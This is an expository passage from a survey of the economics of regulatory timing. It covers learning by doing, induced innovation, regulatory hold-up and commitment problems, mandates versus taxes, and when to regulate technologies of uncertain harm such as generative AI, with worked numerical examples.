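Schwoon and Tol mainly object that the model lets the economy change its level of cuts instantly and at no extra cost. Cars and refrigerators last at least ten years, and power stations and grids last 30 to 50. When Schwoon and Tol add a penalty for rapid change, the best initial cut rises considerably, and learning by doing then has little further effect on it, or even reduces it. In the two-decade example, suppose the coefficient halves by itself, but firms also pay half the square of the difference between the two decades' cuts. The best first cut then rises from 3.3 to 4.3 without any learning. A regulator may therefore have good reason to start early even if the rule does nothing to encourage invention. Grubb and Wieners (2020) argue in *Modeling Myths* that many standard climate models still leave this effect out,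 because they assume that the cost of cutting emissions in one period doesn't depend on earlier cuts.

### Comparing like with like

In *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy* (2007), Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl explain a problem that Lise-Lotte Pade and Mads Greaker found in how Goulder and Mathai isolated the effect of induced progress. Goulder and Mathai compared a case with only ordinary progress to one with induced progress added on top, so control costs fell faster in the second case. Faster-falling costs are a reason to wait whatever makes them fall, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the source of progress matters.

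In the two-decade example, steady learning reduces the coefficient to 0.55 and lowers the best first cut from 5 to 4.5 compared with no progress. If the coefficient had fallen to 0.55 by itself, the best first cut would have been only 3.5. For the same fall in cost, then, learning by doing raises the first cut by one unit. Regulators usually need this second comparison, because they rarely doubt that techniques will get cheaper but have to find out whether that depends on the rule.

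Greaker and Pade (2008), in *Optimal CO2 abatement and technological change*, apply the same correction to research. They first find the best tax when inventors respond to it, then find the best tax again, treating the resulting series of inventions as if it would have happened anyway. In their simulations, the tax should start higher when inventors respond to it if either knowledge spills over, so that each invention makes later ones easier, or weak patent protection lets rivals copy.

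In this model, the government sets a tax and private firms decide how much to invent and how much equipment to install, whereas Goulder and Mathai's planner controls research and emissions cuts directly. Goulder and Mathai also assumed that other policies already corrected every failure in the market for inventions. Without that assumption, research can justify a higher tax today.

### When inventors need customers soon

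Gerlagh and colleagues trace the disagreement between research models and learning models largely to the policies available to the government. A government that can pay for exactly the right research does not need to create early demand for control equipment, because it can fund the research first and require the equipment once it is cheap. But private research on a single technique is hard to subsidise accurately, partly because most national accounts do not record research as a separate activity. Gerlagh and colleagues therefore assume that the government has only an emissions tax.

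Patents in Gerlagh and colleagues' model expire after one period, which is ten years in the simulations. An inventor who designs equipment that nobody will buy for 15 years therefore earns nothing from it. This makes research resemble learning by doing, because in both cases techniques improve only if firms start using them fairly soon. Gerlagh and colleagues prove that for any research model of this kind, they can construct a learning model with the same best tax and the same cuts in every period.

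In both models the tax should be higher than the Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm from pollution alone. In the two-decade example with steady learning, the Pigouvian tax is 6.0 in both decades. If rivals can copy what a firm learns, the firm ignores the value of learning, and a tax of 6.0 leads to a first-decade cut of only 3.0 units. Reaching the best cut of 4.5 units requires a first-decade tax of 9.0, 50% above the Pigouvian level. The tax can return to 6.0 in the second decade because no later decade would benefit from further learning.

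In the research model the relationship is

tax ÷ Pigouvian tax = 1 + k × (value of knowledge ÷ value of current pollution control),

where k is a constant, about 0.17 with the parameters that Gerlagh and colleagues use. The value of knowledge includes what it will save on all future pollution control. It is therefore large compared with the value of current control when the control industry is small and growing fast. If the value of control grew at 5% a year for ever, knowledge would be worth about two and a half times one decade's control, and the tax would be about 42% above the Pigouvian level. At 1% a year it would be only about 14% above.

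In the simulations, growth starts fast and then slows. Carbon-free energy (excluding hydropower and biomass) begins at 0.5% of fossil energy in 2000. The best tax starts at about twice the Pigouvian level, and the ratio falls steadily as the industry matures. Doubling the length of each period, which also doubles the life of a patent, barely changes this ratio.

This is a good argument for a strict early rule, though it supports making the rule strict more clearly than making it early. Carbon-free energy grows faster in the simulation where the government has every policy it needs and sets the tax at the Pigouvian level, because subsidies encourage invention more cheaply. When Gerlagh and colleagues hold environmental damage constant, the government with more policies starts with slightly less carbon-free energy but catches up by about 2040. These differences are small compared with the effect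 of having a climate policy at all. A regulator who cannot subsidise research has a reason to set a tighter limit than the pollution alone would justify, and to narrow that gap as the technology matures.

### How much difference induced progress makes

William Nordhaus's R&DICE model adds research to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Goulder reports that the extra research adds fairly little to the net benefits of climate policy in this model, and Nordhaus concluded that innovation affects emissions less than substituting other inputs for carbon does.

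One reason for this result is crowding out, in which research on one problem takes money and researchers away from others. Nordhaus fixed the total amount of research, so every extra dollar of energy research displaced a dollar of other research. In *ENTICE*, Popp (2003) built a version of DICE in which half of the extra energy research displaces other research. To account for the displaced research, the model removes $2 of physical capital for each extra $1 of energy research, since research benefits society about four times as much as ordinary investment.

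With these assumptions, the best carbon tax is worth $1.74 trillion if research does not respond to it and $1.88 trillion if it does, a gain of 8.3%. In the version Popp published in 2004, the gain is 9.4%. The gain comes almost entirely from cheaper control. The best tax hardly changes, and after a century the temperature is only 0.04% lower. Until about 2125, the policy's cumulative benefits are smaller with induced research than without it, because the costs of research come first.

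The size of the gain depends heavily on how much other research is lost.

| Extra gain from induced research | All displaced | Half displaced | None displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research adjusts to its new cost | 1.8% | 8.3% | 43.6% |
| Energy research stays at its historical level | 7.6% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Popp's evidence on displacement is weak. In American data for 1972 to 1998, an extra dollar of energy research was associated with a 41-cent fall in other research. The standard error was $1.09, so the data are compatible with both no displacement and complete displacement. Subsidies that corrected the shortage of energy research would raise the gain from 8.3% to 14%.

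Alan Manne and Richard Richels obtained much larger savings from learning by doing. In their model, the cost of new electricity technologies starts at 9.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and falls by 20% each time cumulative experience doubles, until it reaches a minimum of either 5.5 or 3.5 cents. Producers need about six times their initial experience to reach the higher minimum, and about 23 times to reach the lower one. Learning reduces the cost of meeting a 550 ppm target by 42% with the higher minimum and by 72% with the lower.

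Goulder warns against crediting these savings to policy. They arise mainly because cheap clean electricity lowers emissions even without a climate policy, especially after 2060, leaving less to cut. Manne and Richels did not run the case that would separate learning caused by policy from learning that would have happened anyway. Popp adds that learning models overstate the savings because they omit crowding out. Learning also made almost no difference to the best timing in Manne and Richels's model, which suggests that a technique can become much cheaper with use without giving the regulator a strong reason to require it sooner.

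### Starting research, announcing a rule and enforcing it

Much of this dispute is about what "early" means. A government can start research early, announce a rule early or enforce it early, and the models support these to different degrees. These models also omit the widening technology gap that makes delay costly in the growth models. Including it would strengthen the case for starting research early.

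The case for early action is strongest for research. In the simulation where Gerlagh and colleagues give the government every policy it needs, research comes first and widespread use of the equipment follows. Crowding out limits how fast research should grow, so it is a stronger objection to a crash programme than to a modest start.

Goulder tested the value of an early announcement using a model of the American economy built with the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. A carbon tax of $25 a ton takes effect in 2010, either as a surprise or after ten years' notice. To make the cases comparable, Goulder lowers the announced tax until total emissions are the same. Alternative energy firms increase their research only in 2010 if the tax is a surprise, but start in 2000 if they have notice. Spreading the expansion over ten years is cheaper because installing twice as much new equipment at once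 costs more than twice as much. Fossil fuel firms save money in the same way by shrinking gradually. Early notice reduces the present value of the cost to the economy between 2000 and 2100 by 34%, from $272.8 billion to $181.2 billion.

That figure is probably near the top of the range for a real announcement. Few rules come as a complete surprise, and the saving shrinks if firms doubt that the government will enforce the tax. Some of the cost also arrives sooner, because firms begin to adjust before the tax applies.

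Announcing a rule in advance can't replace enforcing it where people learn only by using a technique. It also doesn't help an inventor whose patent will expire before the rule takes effect. If a patent lasts 20 years, a manufacturer who invents a cheaper scrubber today can profit from a rule that takes effect in five years, but not from one that takes effect in 25, when rivals will be free to copy the design. The IPCC also distinguishes between when a policy starts and when the largest emissions cuts happen. When progress comes from research, the best carbon tax has to start early even if most of the cuts come later.

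Early enforcement can cover only some polluters. In the earlier example, each of 100 coal-fired stations needs a $50 million scrubber and does $3 million of harm a year without one. Builders in this version learn only by installing scrubbers, and after installing 20 they can supply the rest for $30 million each. If every station has to order at once, each pays $50 million.

| Date when the rule applies | Cost of scrubbers | Harm before they are installed | Total |
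|---|---|---|---|
| Now, for all 100 stations | $5.0 billion | $0 | $5.0 billion |
| In five years, for all 100 | $5.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Now for 20, in five years for 80 | $3.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Now for 10, in five years for 90 | $5.0 billion | $1.35 billion | $6.35 billion |

Starting with 20 stations is the cheapest plan. Starting with 10 is much worse than covering all 100 at once, because builders never gain enough experience to lower the price. A regulator considering a staged rule therefore needs some idea of how much use it takes to make a technique cheaper. The owners of the first 20 stations would also together pay $400 million more than 20 later buyers. The government may need to compensate these early owners, because the experience they pay for mostly benefits others.

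## Models of bargaining between regulators and firms

Early notice of a rule saves money only if firms believe the regulator will enforce it, and they may have good reason to doubt that. A technology-forcing mandate is affordable only if somebody invents a cheaper technique, and the firms best placed to do so are often the ones that would have to comply. If none of them invents one, the regulator must either impose a rule whose costs exceed its benefits or back down.

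### Withholding an invention to escape a rule

Suppose a mandate covers a single firm. Complying would cost the firm 100 with existing techniques, or 30 with a new one that costs 20 to develop, and would prevent harm worth 60. If the firm develops the technique, the regulator enforces the rule, because 30 is less than 60, and the firm pays 50 in all. If the firm does nothing, compliance would cost more than the harm it prevents, so the regulator waives the rule and the firm pays nothing. The firm therefore does nothing, although society would have gained 10 from the invention. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) analyses this strategic refusal to invest, known as regulatory hold-up.

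The regulator in this example loses despite knowing every number. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied a regulator with less information. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, explains that Yao treats the car industry as one decision-maker facing a regulator who cannot promise to keep a standard and does not know how much the industry could invent. As a result, the industry invests too little. Such a regulator also has trouble telling a firm that tried and failed from one that barely tried.

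Suppose a rival has to meet the same rule at the same costs. If only the first firm invents the technique, it can charge the rival a licence fee of up to 70, the amount the technique saves the rival. At the maximum fee, the first firm pays 50 to develop the technique and comply, collects 70, and ends up 20 ahead.

| First firm's gain or loss | Rival does not invent | Rival invents |
|---|---|---|
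| First firm does not invent | 0 | −100 |
| First firm invents | +20 | −50 |

Each firm does better by inventing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither invented. But this result depends on the fee. If the two firms split the 70 evenly, a lone inventor collects 35 and loses 15. Each firm will then invent only if it expects the other to, since otherwise both can count on a waiver. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, finds a similar problem when firms expect a conventional standard. Firms tend to imitate one another, so the same rule can lead to a lot of investment or very little.

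Puller describes cases in which firms appear to have used rules against their rivals. Unocal, an oil company, showed California regulators that certain changes to petrol would cut emissions fairly cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for patents. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to charge other refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then supported international limits that smaller producers were not ready to meet. Rivalry can produce the invention a regulator wants, but the inventor has an interest in a standard that fits its own patent, even if another standard would be better.

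Rivals also have a strong reason to cooperate. In the example, an invention by one firm leaves the two firms 80 worse off in total, so the potential loser would pay the other not to invent. A joint research programme could also prevent invention if all of an industry's research went through it. Puller is less worried about such programmes when members can still do their own research.

### Tighter rules for firms that invent

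A regulator may also tighten a rule once a firm finds a cheaper way to meet it, which is known as the ratchet problem. Suppose a firm has to remove 10 tonnes of a pollutant at a cost of 4 per tonne. It could spend 10 to develop a method that costs 2 per tonne, which would cut its bill from 40 to 20. If the regulator then raises the requirement to 20 tonnes, the bill returns to 40 and the firm has lost the 10 it spent on research. A firm that expects this will not develop the method.

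Puller's model includes both the ratchet and the incentive to raise rivals' costs. The regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to innovate, the regulator revises the standard, and the firms compete for customers. Puller solves the model for one set of assumed costs and compares a regulator who can revise the standard with one who cannot.

| | Harm per unit of output that the standard removes | Innovation | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
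|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, standard fixed in advance | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, standard open to revision | 77% | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, standard fixed in advance | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, standard open to revision | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A single firm stops innovating when the regulator can revise the standard. With two firms, the freedom to revise reduces innovation only slightly, because a firm that holds back risks letting its rival invent and trigger a stricter standard. But if the firms can copy each other, innovation falls steadily as more of each firm's technology leaks to the other, and reaches zero once 80% of it does. In the licence example, free copying would leave the inventor with a loss of 50 and no fee.

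A regulator who can't commit to a standard sometimes gets more innovation than one who can. When one firm's basic compliance cost is about two to three times the other's, the low-cost firm innovates more if the standard is open to revision, because it hopes for a standard strict enough to drive its rival out. If the gap is smaller, the regulator relaxes the standard to preserve competition, and if it is much larger, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the assumed costs and demand, and are hard to match to a real industry. The results suggest that rivalry can offset the ratchet, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

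A tax reverses these incentives. When a better technique reduces pollution, the last tonne usually does less harm, so the regulator lowers the tax. A large firm that invents such a technique therefore pays less on its remaining emissions, although its rivals pay less too. Kennedy and Laplante, in *Environmental policy and time consistency*, show that this incentive does not arise if every tonne does the same harm, because the best tax does not change. If each extra tonne does more harm than the last, the regulator has to adjust the tax after firms adopt the technique. This works well with many firms, but with only a few, each adopts too eagerly to bring the tax down.

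Kennedy and Laplante find the opposite error with tradable permits, which let firms buy and sell rights to pollute. When a regulator faces a few large firms, it may have to change the supply of permits after they adopt a technique, and in that case the firms adopt too little. Puller, however, assumes that firms buy all their permits at auction and finds that permits create the same incentives as a tax. The way a government hands out permits may therefore affect how much firms invent.

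### Promises that later governments may not keep

Waivers and ratchets both arise from the commitment problem, a regulator's inability to convince firms that it will enforce an announced rule when the date arrives. Even a strong, honest regulator can face this problem. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, describe a government that sets a high carbon tax to encourage investment in clean technology. Once firms have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Firms that expect this do not invest. Hepburn and colleagues propose delegation, an idea from monetary policy, where governments leave interest rates to central banks partly because voters and politicians would be tempted to change course.

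*Pollution permits and environmental innovation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1996) models an outside inventor who owns no polluting plants and lives on licence fees. The inventor may find a device that eliminates pollution, and a patent prevents anyone from copying it. The government can still sell pollution permits, which compete with the device because a firm can operate with either one. After the invention, the government wants as many firms as possible to use the device, so it offers permits at a price near zero. The inventor has to undercut that price and earns nothing. Because the inventor foresees this, they do no research.

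Suppose 100 firms place values on the right to operate that are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so at a price of 30, 70 of them want it. The device costs nothing to install.

| What the government does | Licence price | Licences sold | Inventor's revenue | Firms still polluting after the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues no permits | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Sets the permit price after the invention | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
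| Issues 40 permits in advance and no more later | 30 | 30 | 900 | 40 |
| Issues 40 rights in advance that cost 45 each to use | Just under 45 | 55 | About 2,475 | 0 |

Issuing no permits rewards the inventor well but forces every firm to close if the research fails. Ordinary advance permits prevent those closures, but their holders keep polluting after the invention because they have already paid for the permits. Laffont and Tirole prefer pollution rights that carry a fee for use. If the research fails, 40 firms pay the fee of 45 and operate. If it succeeds, they buy the device instead. Their most pessimistic result, in the second row, holds only if the government sets its price before the inventor does. If both set prices simultaneously, the inventor may keep some profit.

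A waiver under a mandate acts like a permit. If a regulator grants free waivers after an inventor has produced a compliance technique, no firm will pay much for the technique.

Politicians can also use technology to bind their successors. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, considers policymakers who fear losing power, or who give the present extra weight whenever a decision falls due. Suppose a government values a cost or benefit t years away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its full amount. It plans a rule that will cost 100 in year 10 and bring a benefit of 180 in year 20. Today the cost counts as 50 and the benefit as 60, so the rule looks worthwhile. In year 10 the cost counts as 100 and the benefit as only 90, so the government cancels it. If research now can reduce the cost to 80, the government in year 10 will go ahead. Today's government would pay up to 20 for that research,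 made up of 10 for the cost saving, which is all it would pay if the rule were sure to survive anyway, and 10 to bind its successor.

Harstad's 2015 working paper, *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, concludes that basic research deserves a higher subsidy than equipment because other investments build on it, so it influences more later decisions. It also concludes that governments should tax investment in adapting to climate change, since adaptation makes later governments less inclined to cut emissions.

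Acemoglu and Rafey (2023), in *Mirage on the horizon*, find a similar danger in geoengineering, the deliberate intervention in the climate to offset warming. A breakthrough would reduce the harm from carbon dioxide, so a future government would set a lower carbon tax. Firms that expect the lower tax invest less in clean technology now. Under some conditions, the breakthrough leaves both the environment and society worse off.

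Suppose a firm's pollution does harm worth 60, and switching to a clean technique costs the firm 50 but produces knowledge worth 20 to others. If the firm expects a tax of 60, it switches, at a net cost to society of 30. If everyone instead expects a technical fix that will reduce the harm to 45, the firm expects a tax of 45 and keeps polluting, which costs society 45 instead of 30. Today's government would like to promise a tax above 50, but once the firm has made its choice, a later government has no reason to charge more than 45. Without the knowledge spillover, the fix would be an improvement, because the remaining harm of 45 is less than the 50 it costs to switch.

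### Mandates and taxes as spurs to invention

Even a credible mandate may encourage the wrong inventions. *Mandates and the Incentive for Environmental Innovation* (Clancy and Moschini, 2018) compares a carbon tax with a mandate that sets a minimum quantity of clean energy. The mandate gives relatively strong incentives for modest improvements but weak incentives for large ones.

A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose people use 100 units of energy whatever the price. A dirty unit costs 50 to produce and causes harm worth 30, while a clean unit costs 100. The government can require 20 clean units or tax each dirty unit at 30. The table gives the most an inventor could earn by charging every user the same licence fee.

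| Cost of a clean unit after the invention | Inventor's revenue with the mandate | Inventor's revenue with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

The mandate guarantees 20 sales to an inventor who reduces the cost to 90, even though a dirty unit costs society only 80 including the harm. It offers much less than the tax does to an inventor who reduces the cost to 60, because nobody has to buy more than 20 units. Under the tax, an inventor who reduces the cost only to 90 sells nothing, while those who make larger reductions capture the whole market.

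In Clancy and Moschini's model, the best mandate is stricter than it would be without any prospect of innovation, and a regulator who ignores that prospect does much worse. The best mandate also depends more on assumptions about innovation than the best tax does. On average, a tax equal to the harm, with no adjustment for innovation, does better than the best mandate. This result counts strongly against mandates where a government can impose such a tax and keep it in place, but where it cannot, the best mandate is still better than doing nothing.

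Taxes can share a problem with mandates. Krysiak (2011), in *Environmental regulation, technological diversity, and the dynamics of technological change*, examines industries in which several compliance techniques could develop side by side. Under either a tax or a standard, firms use only the technique that is cheapest now, and developers improve only that one. Suppose a filter costs 40 and can never cost less than 35, while a redesigned furnace costs 50 but would cost only 15 if enough firms used it. Every firm buys the filter, and nobody develops the furnace. Path dependence, which kept research on coal in the growth models, here keeps research on an inferior way of cleaning up.

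Krysiak finds that tradable permits lead to slower progress but can keep more than one technique in development. This is an argument against a very early mandate, because regulators and firms know least about the long-run cost of each technique at the start. A rule that specifies a result and lets firms choose the technique avoids requiring a particular one, such as a filter, by law, though in Krysiak's model all firms may still choose the same one.

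### Making an early mandate credible

The lone firm in the first example withheld its invention because it expected a waiver. Suppose the law instead lets it pay a charge of 60 if it does not comply. The regulator has little reason to waive the charge, which moves money from the firm to the government without using up resources. The firm now invents, because inventing and complying costs it only 50. Any charge above 50 would work as long as the firm could stay open after paying it. If the firm would close at 55, the charge has to fall between 50 and 55. If it would close at 45, any charge high enough to make it invent would also be high enough to close it, so the regulator again has to choose between a ruinous penalty and a waiver. A threat to shut down a whole industry is therefore less credible than a charge the industry can survive.

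Gersbach and Glazer conclude that an emissions tax alone may not overcome hold-up, but that tradable permits can. Permits can lead to an outcome in which every firm invests and the government keeps the rule, even if the permit price is low and no permits are traded. A likely reason is that a firm that has invested can sell spare permits to one that has not, so it benefits from enforcement. Little trading in permits may therefore mean that firms have cut pollution a great deal.

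Rivalry works best when patents are strong and the industry is large. The firm in the licence example spends 50 on inventing and complying. To come out ahead, it needs more than 50 in licence fees if it has one rival, but only just over 5 from each if it has ten.

Outside inventors weaken hold-up more directly because a waiver saves them nothing. If the charge is 60, an equipment maker could develop the technique for 20 and license it to the lone firm for up to 30. Once the technique exists, the regulator can also see the actual cost of compliance. But if the regulator then cuts the charge below 50, the equipment maker loses money, which is Laffont and Tirole's problem again. Kolstad, in *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation*, adds that such an inventor earns different returns under a tax than under permits, even when either policy could support the ideal amount of innovation.

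A date fixed in law helps by making relief harder to get, and European lawmakers have chosen fixed dates for AI rules. It does not have to make relief impossible. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, models a firm that can improve its product in advance or make expensive changes at the last minute. The agency in charge always wants to enforce the standard, because the legislators who wrote the rule oversee its budget. A president who cares about the wider cost may be able to overrule the agency, but the firm does not know. In the final round of the game, the firm makes a fraction of the ideal advance investment equal to

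(1 − p)(1 + r) ÷ [1 + (1 − p)r],

where p is the probability of relief and r is the cost of a last-minute improvement relative to the same improvement made in advance. If last-minute changes cost three times as much, a 50% chance of relief reduces advance investment by only 20%, and a 90% chance reduces it by 69%. This may explain why American carmakers invested in pollution controls in the 1970s even while they lobbied for, and won, some delays.

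Reputation also helps, because a president who grants relief once shows firms that the agency can be overruled, and they then make no advance investment in the next round. That alone can make refusing relief worthwhile, although an approaching election makes the next round seem less important.

Some models favour more flexibility. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government sometimes does best by making a strict rule likely but not certain. Cho, Scheller-Wolf and colleagues (2020) find that rules do more to encourage a new green technology if they take into account how many firms can already comply. A firm that innovates under such a rule may help trigger a standard its rivals cannot meet. But a monopolist, or a group of firms acting together, can avoid the standard by making sure no firm can comply.

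A fixed deadline or a high charge works only if firms cannot fake compliance. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models carmakers that can respond to emission rules by innovating or by cheating, so the regulator also needs tests that are hard to cheat.

A fixed date is also risky because firms may never find the technique. Laffont and Tirole's rights to pollute suggest that the regulator can limit the damage by setting the charge for missing the date when it sets the date. If nobody finds a cheaper technique, the lone firm pays 60 and keeps operating, and society avoids spending 100 to prevent 60 of harm. Firms still have a reason to look for the technique, and the regulator does not have to decide which requests for a delay are honest.

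## Models of regulating a technology whose harm is uncertain

In the models discussed so far, the regulator knows how much harm a technology does and is unsure only how much it will cost firms to prevent it. But sometimes nobody knows yet whether a new technology is harmful. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if the cost of control never falls, because the regulator may learn that the rule is unnecessary.

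Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is, it causes 20 units of harm before anyone finds out and another 100 afterwards. A rule costs firms 50 units whenever it takes effect and prevents all harm from then on. Regulating now therefore costs 50, while never regulating has an expected cost of 60. If the regulator waits to find out whether the technology is harmful and imposes the rule only if it is, the expected cost falls to 35. The saving of 15 compared with regulating now is the option value, the gain from postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until more is known.

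| | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rule now, if firms can recover the cost later | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Wait, if a late rule still stops the damage | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| Wait, if a late rule cannot stop the damage | 0 | 120 | 60 |

Waiting beats the early rule here only because firms can't get their 50 back. If they could recover it once the technology proved harmless, acting at once would be cheaper. Irreversible damage also favours acting at once. If nobody can withdraw the technology after people come to depend on it, a late rule is useless and waiting costs 60. With these numbers, the regulator should act now if there is more than a 60% chance that a late rule would be useless.

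The example also assumes that the extent of the harm will become known whether or not anyone uses the technology. If it becomes known only through use, a rule that prevents use also prevents learning. Economists who model new technologies disagree about when to regulate largely because they make different assumptions about how this learning happens.

### Learning while most of the economy waits

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back. Their example is schools that cannot remove language models even after learning that the models harm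 students. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

one year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × (old output lost for ever + net damage for ever).

In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then cannot switch back. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. The formula gives these best rates of adoption:

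| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Best share of sectors if it grows 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a more productive technology in the model should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. This is partly because damage grows with the technology's productivity, and partly because a short delay forgoes little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the 2024 published version, Acemoglu and Lensman specify that the result requires damages that are large and proportional to productivity.

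These dates are very sensitive to the growth rate. If a sector is stuck with the technology, the present value of its losses is about 71 times the first year's net damage at 2.6% growth, but 500 times at 3.8%, because that rate is so close to the discount rate. The model does not work if growth exceeds the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about the parameters as huge, so the table is much better evidence for gradual adoption than for waiting 40 or 60 years.

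The case for delay rests on two assumptions. The first is that some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology. If every sector could, the right-hand side of the formula would be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. The second is that society learns about the harm at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. In the slower-growing case, no sector should adopt for about 18 years, yet society still becomes more confident that the technology is safe as those years pass without harm. Waiting would provide no such evidence if harm shows up only through use.

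The model also leaves out inventions that make the technology safer, but its formula can be used to estimate their value. At 2.6% growth, a sector facing damage of four times its output should wait about 40 years before adopting the technology. A safety technique that halved the damage would shorten the wait to about 29 years. Policies that encourage such inventions could therefore be valuable even to people who care mainly about using the technology soon.

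Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a firm's own loss is the square root of the loss to society, so that it loses 2 when society loses 4. After 30 years at 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would have adopted, though the best share is 29%. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need to know the damage in each one. A single tax on all sectors delays adoption without changing its order. If AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy, those companies may still adopt AI under a single tax before a factory whose owner would bear most of the damage from a failure.

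In that situation, the regulator can prohibit use of the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others decide whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some prohibition of this kind is always better than no regulation, and find that combining it with a single tax is generally better than using either alone. They call the prohibition a regulatory sandbox, although that term usually means a supervised trial. The rule starts strict and relaxes as evidence of safety accumulates, whereas the staged mandates discussed earlier cover more firms over time.

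### Two technologies and harm that appears through use

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes that people learn about a technology's harm mainly by using it. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it without trouble, that chance falls to 33%, and if the whole economy does, the chance falls to zero. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 50% however long the regulator waits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose model appears later in this section, describe a related paper by Gans in which learning through use justifies faster adoption, provided people can reverse it.

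The model has two competing technologies and a fixed number of scientists. If one technology improves first, more scientists move to it because its next improvement will sell more widely. Some of this movement is useful, but usually too many scientists move. A scientist who switches to the leading technology gets an equal share of its expected profits, and ignores that the lagging technology's chance of success falls by more than the leading one's rises. This happens even though users can change technologies freely, so it adds to the path dependence in the earlier growth models.

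Gans shows that improving the leading technology can insure against harm, as can the seemingly natural step of moving scientists back to the laggard. Suppose each improvement adds 10 to a technology's quality and a harmful technology does damage of 16. The leader already has one improvement and the laggard has none. A harmful technology is not worth using with one improvement, but with two it has a quality of 20 and is still worth 4. Suppose also that each technology independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, and that some sectors suit one technology better than the other. The next table shows the average benefit across sectors.

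| Next success | Neither harmful | Only the leader harmful | Only the laggard harmful | Both harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader improves again | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Laggard catches up | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.4 |

Catching up is better only if the leader alone is harmful. If both are harmful, only the improved leader is still worth using. With these probabilities, Gans finds that the market puts at least as many scientists on the leader as it should if the damage is 15 or more, but may put too few there if the damage is smaller.

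This kind of insurance works only because damage stays at 16 while quality doubles. If damage grew in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the improved leader would have a quality of 20 and cause damage of 32. Their assumption seems more plausible for a technology whose main danger is misuse, and under it, improving the technology is no substitute for making it safer.

Gans also finds no reason to favour one technology before evidence of harm appears, since the two are equally likely to be dangerous. In the model, the regulator acts once use has shown one technology to be harmful.

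### Liability, taxes and bans

Gans compares four responses to such a warning. A ban on research does worst, because firms can keep using the harmful technology unimproved. A ban on use prevents this, but it also removes the reason to improve the technology until it is worth using. It has the commitment problem too, since the regulator would want to lift the ban if scientists improved the technology anyway. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because firms can return to the technology if it becomes good enough to justify the tax. Liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax.

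Suppose the leading technology is known to cause 16 units of damage but has improved to a quality of 20. The lagging technology has just reached a quality of 10 and has a 50% chance of causing the same damage. A firm that could use either compares their values after tax or expected liability.

| | Value of the leader | Value of the laggard | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value to society | 4 | 2 | Leader would be best |
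| Tax on proven harm | 4 | 10 | Laggard |
| Full liability | 4 | 2 | Leader |
| Liability limited to what the technology earns | 4 | 5 | Laggard |

The tax pushes the firm towards the untested technology. Full liability avoids this because the firm knows it may have to pay for harm that has not yet appeared. But liability has this advantage only if the regulator taxes nothing but proven harm. A tax of 8 on the laggard, equal to its expected harm, would also lead to the right choice. According to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the version of Gans's paper published in 2025 finds that unrestricted taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome. By the January 2025 revision, Gans had also softened the abstract's claim for liability, from being better than prior restrictions in "most" cases to being better in "many".

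Liability works even less well if harm far exceeds what firms can pay. If a product earns 20 and has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 in harm, society's expected loss is 100, against a gain of 20. A company that can pay no more than the 20 it earns expects to pay only 2, so it releases the product. A ban would save society an expected 80. Gans accepts that the case for bans becomes stronger once the harm is too large for further improvement to make up for.

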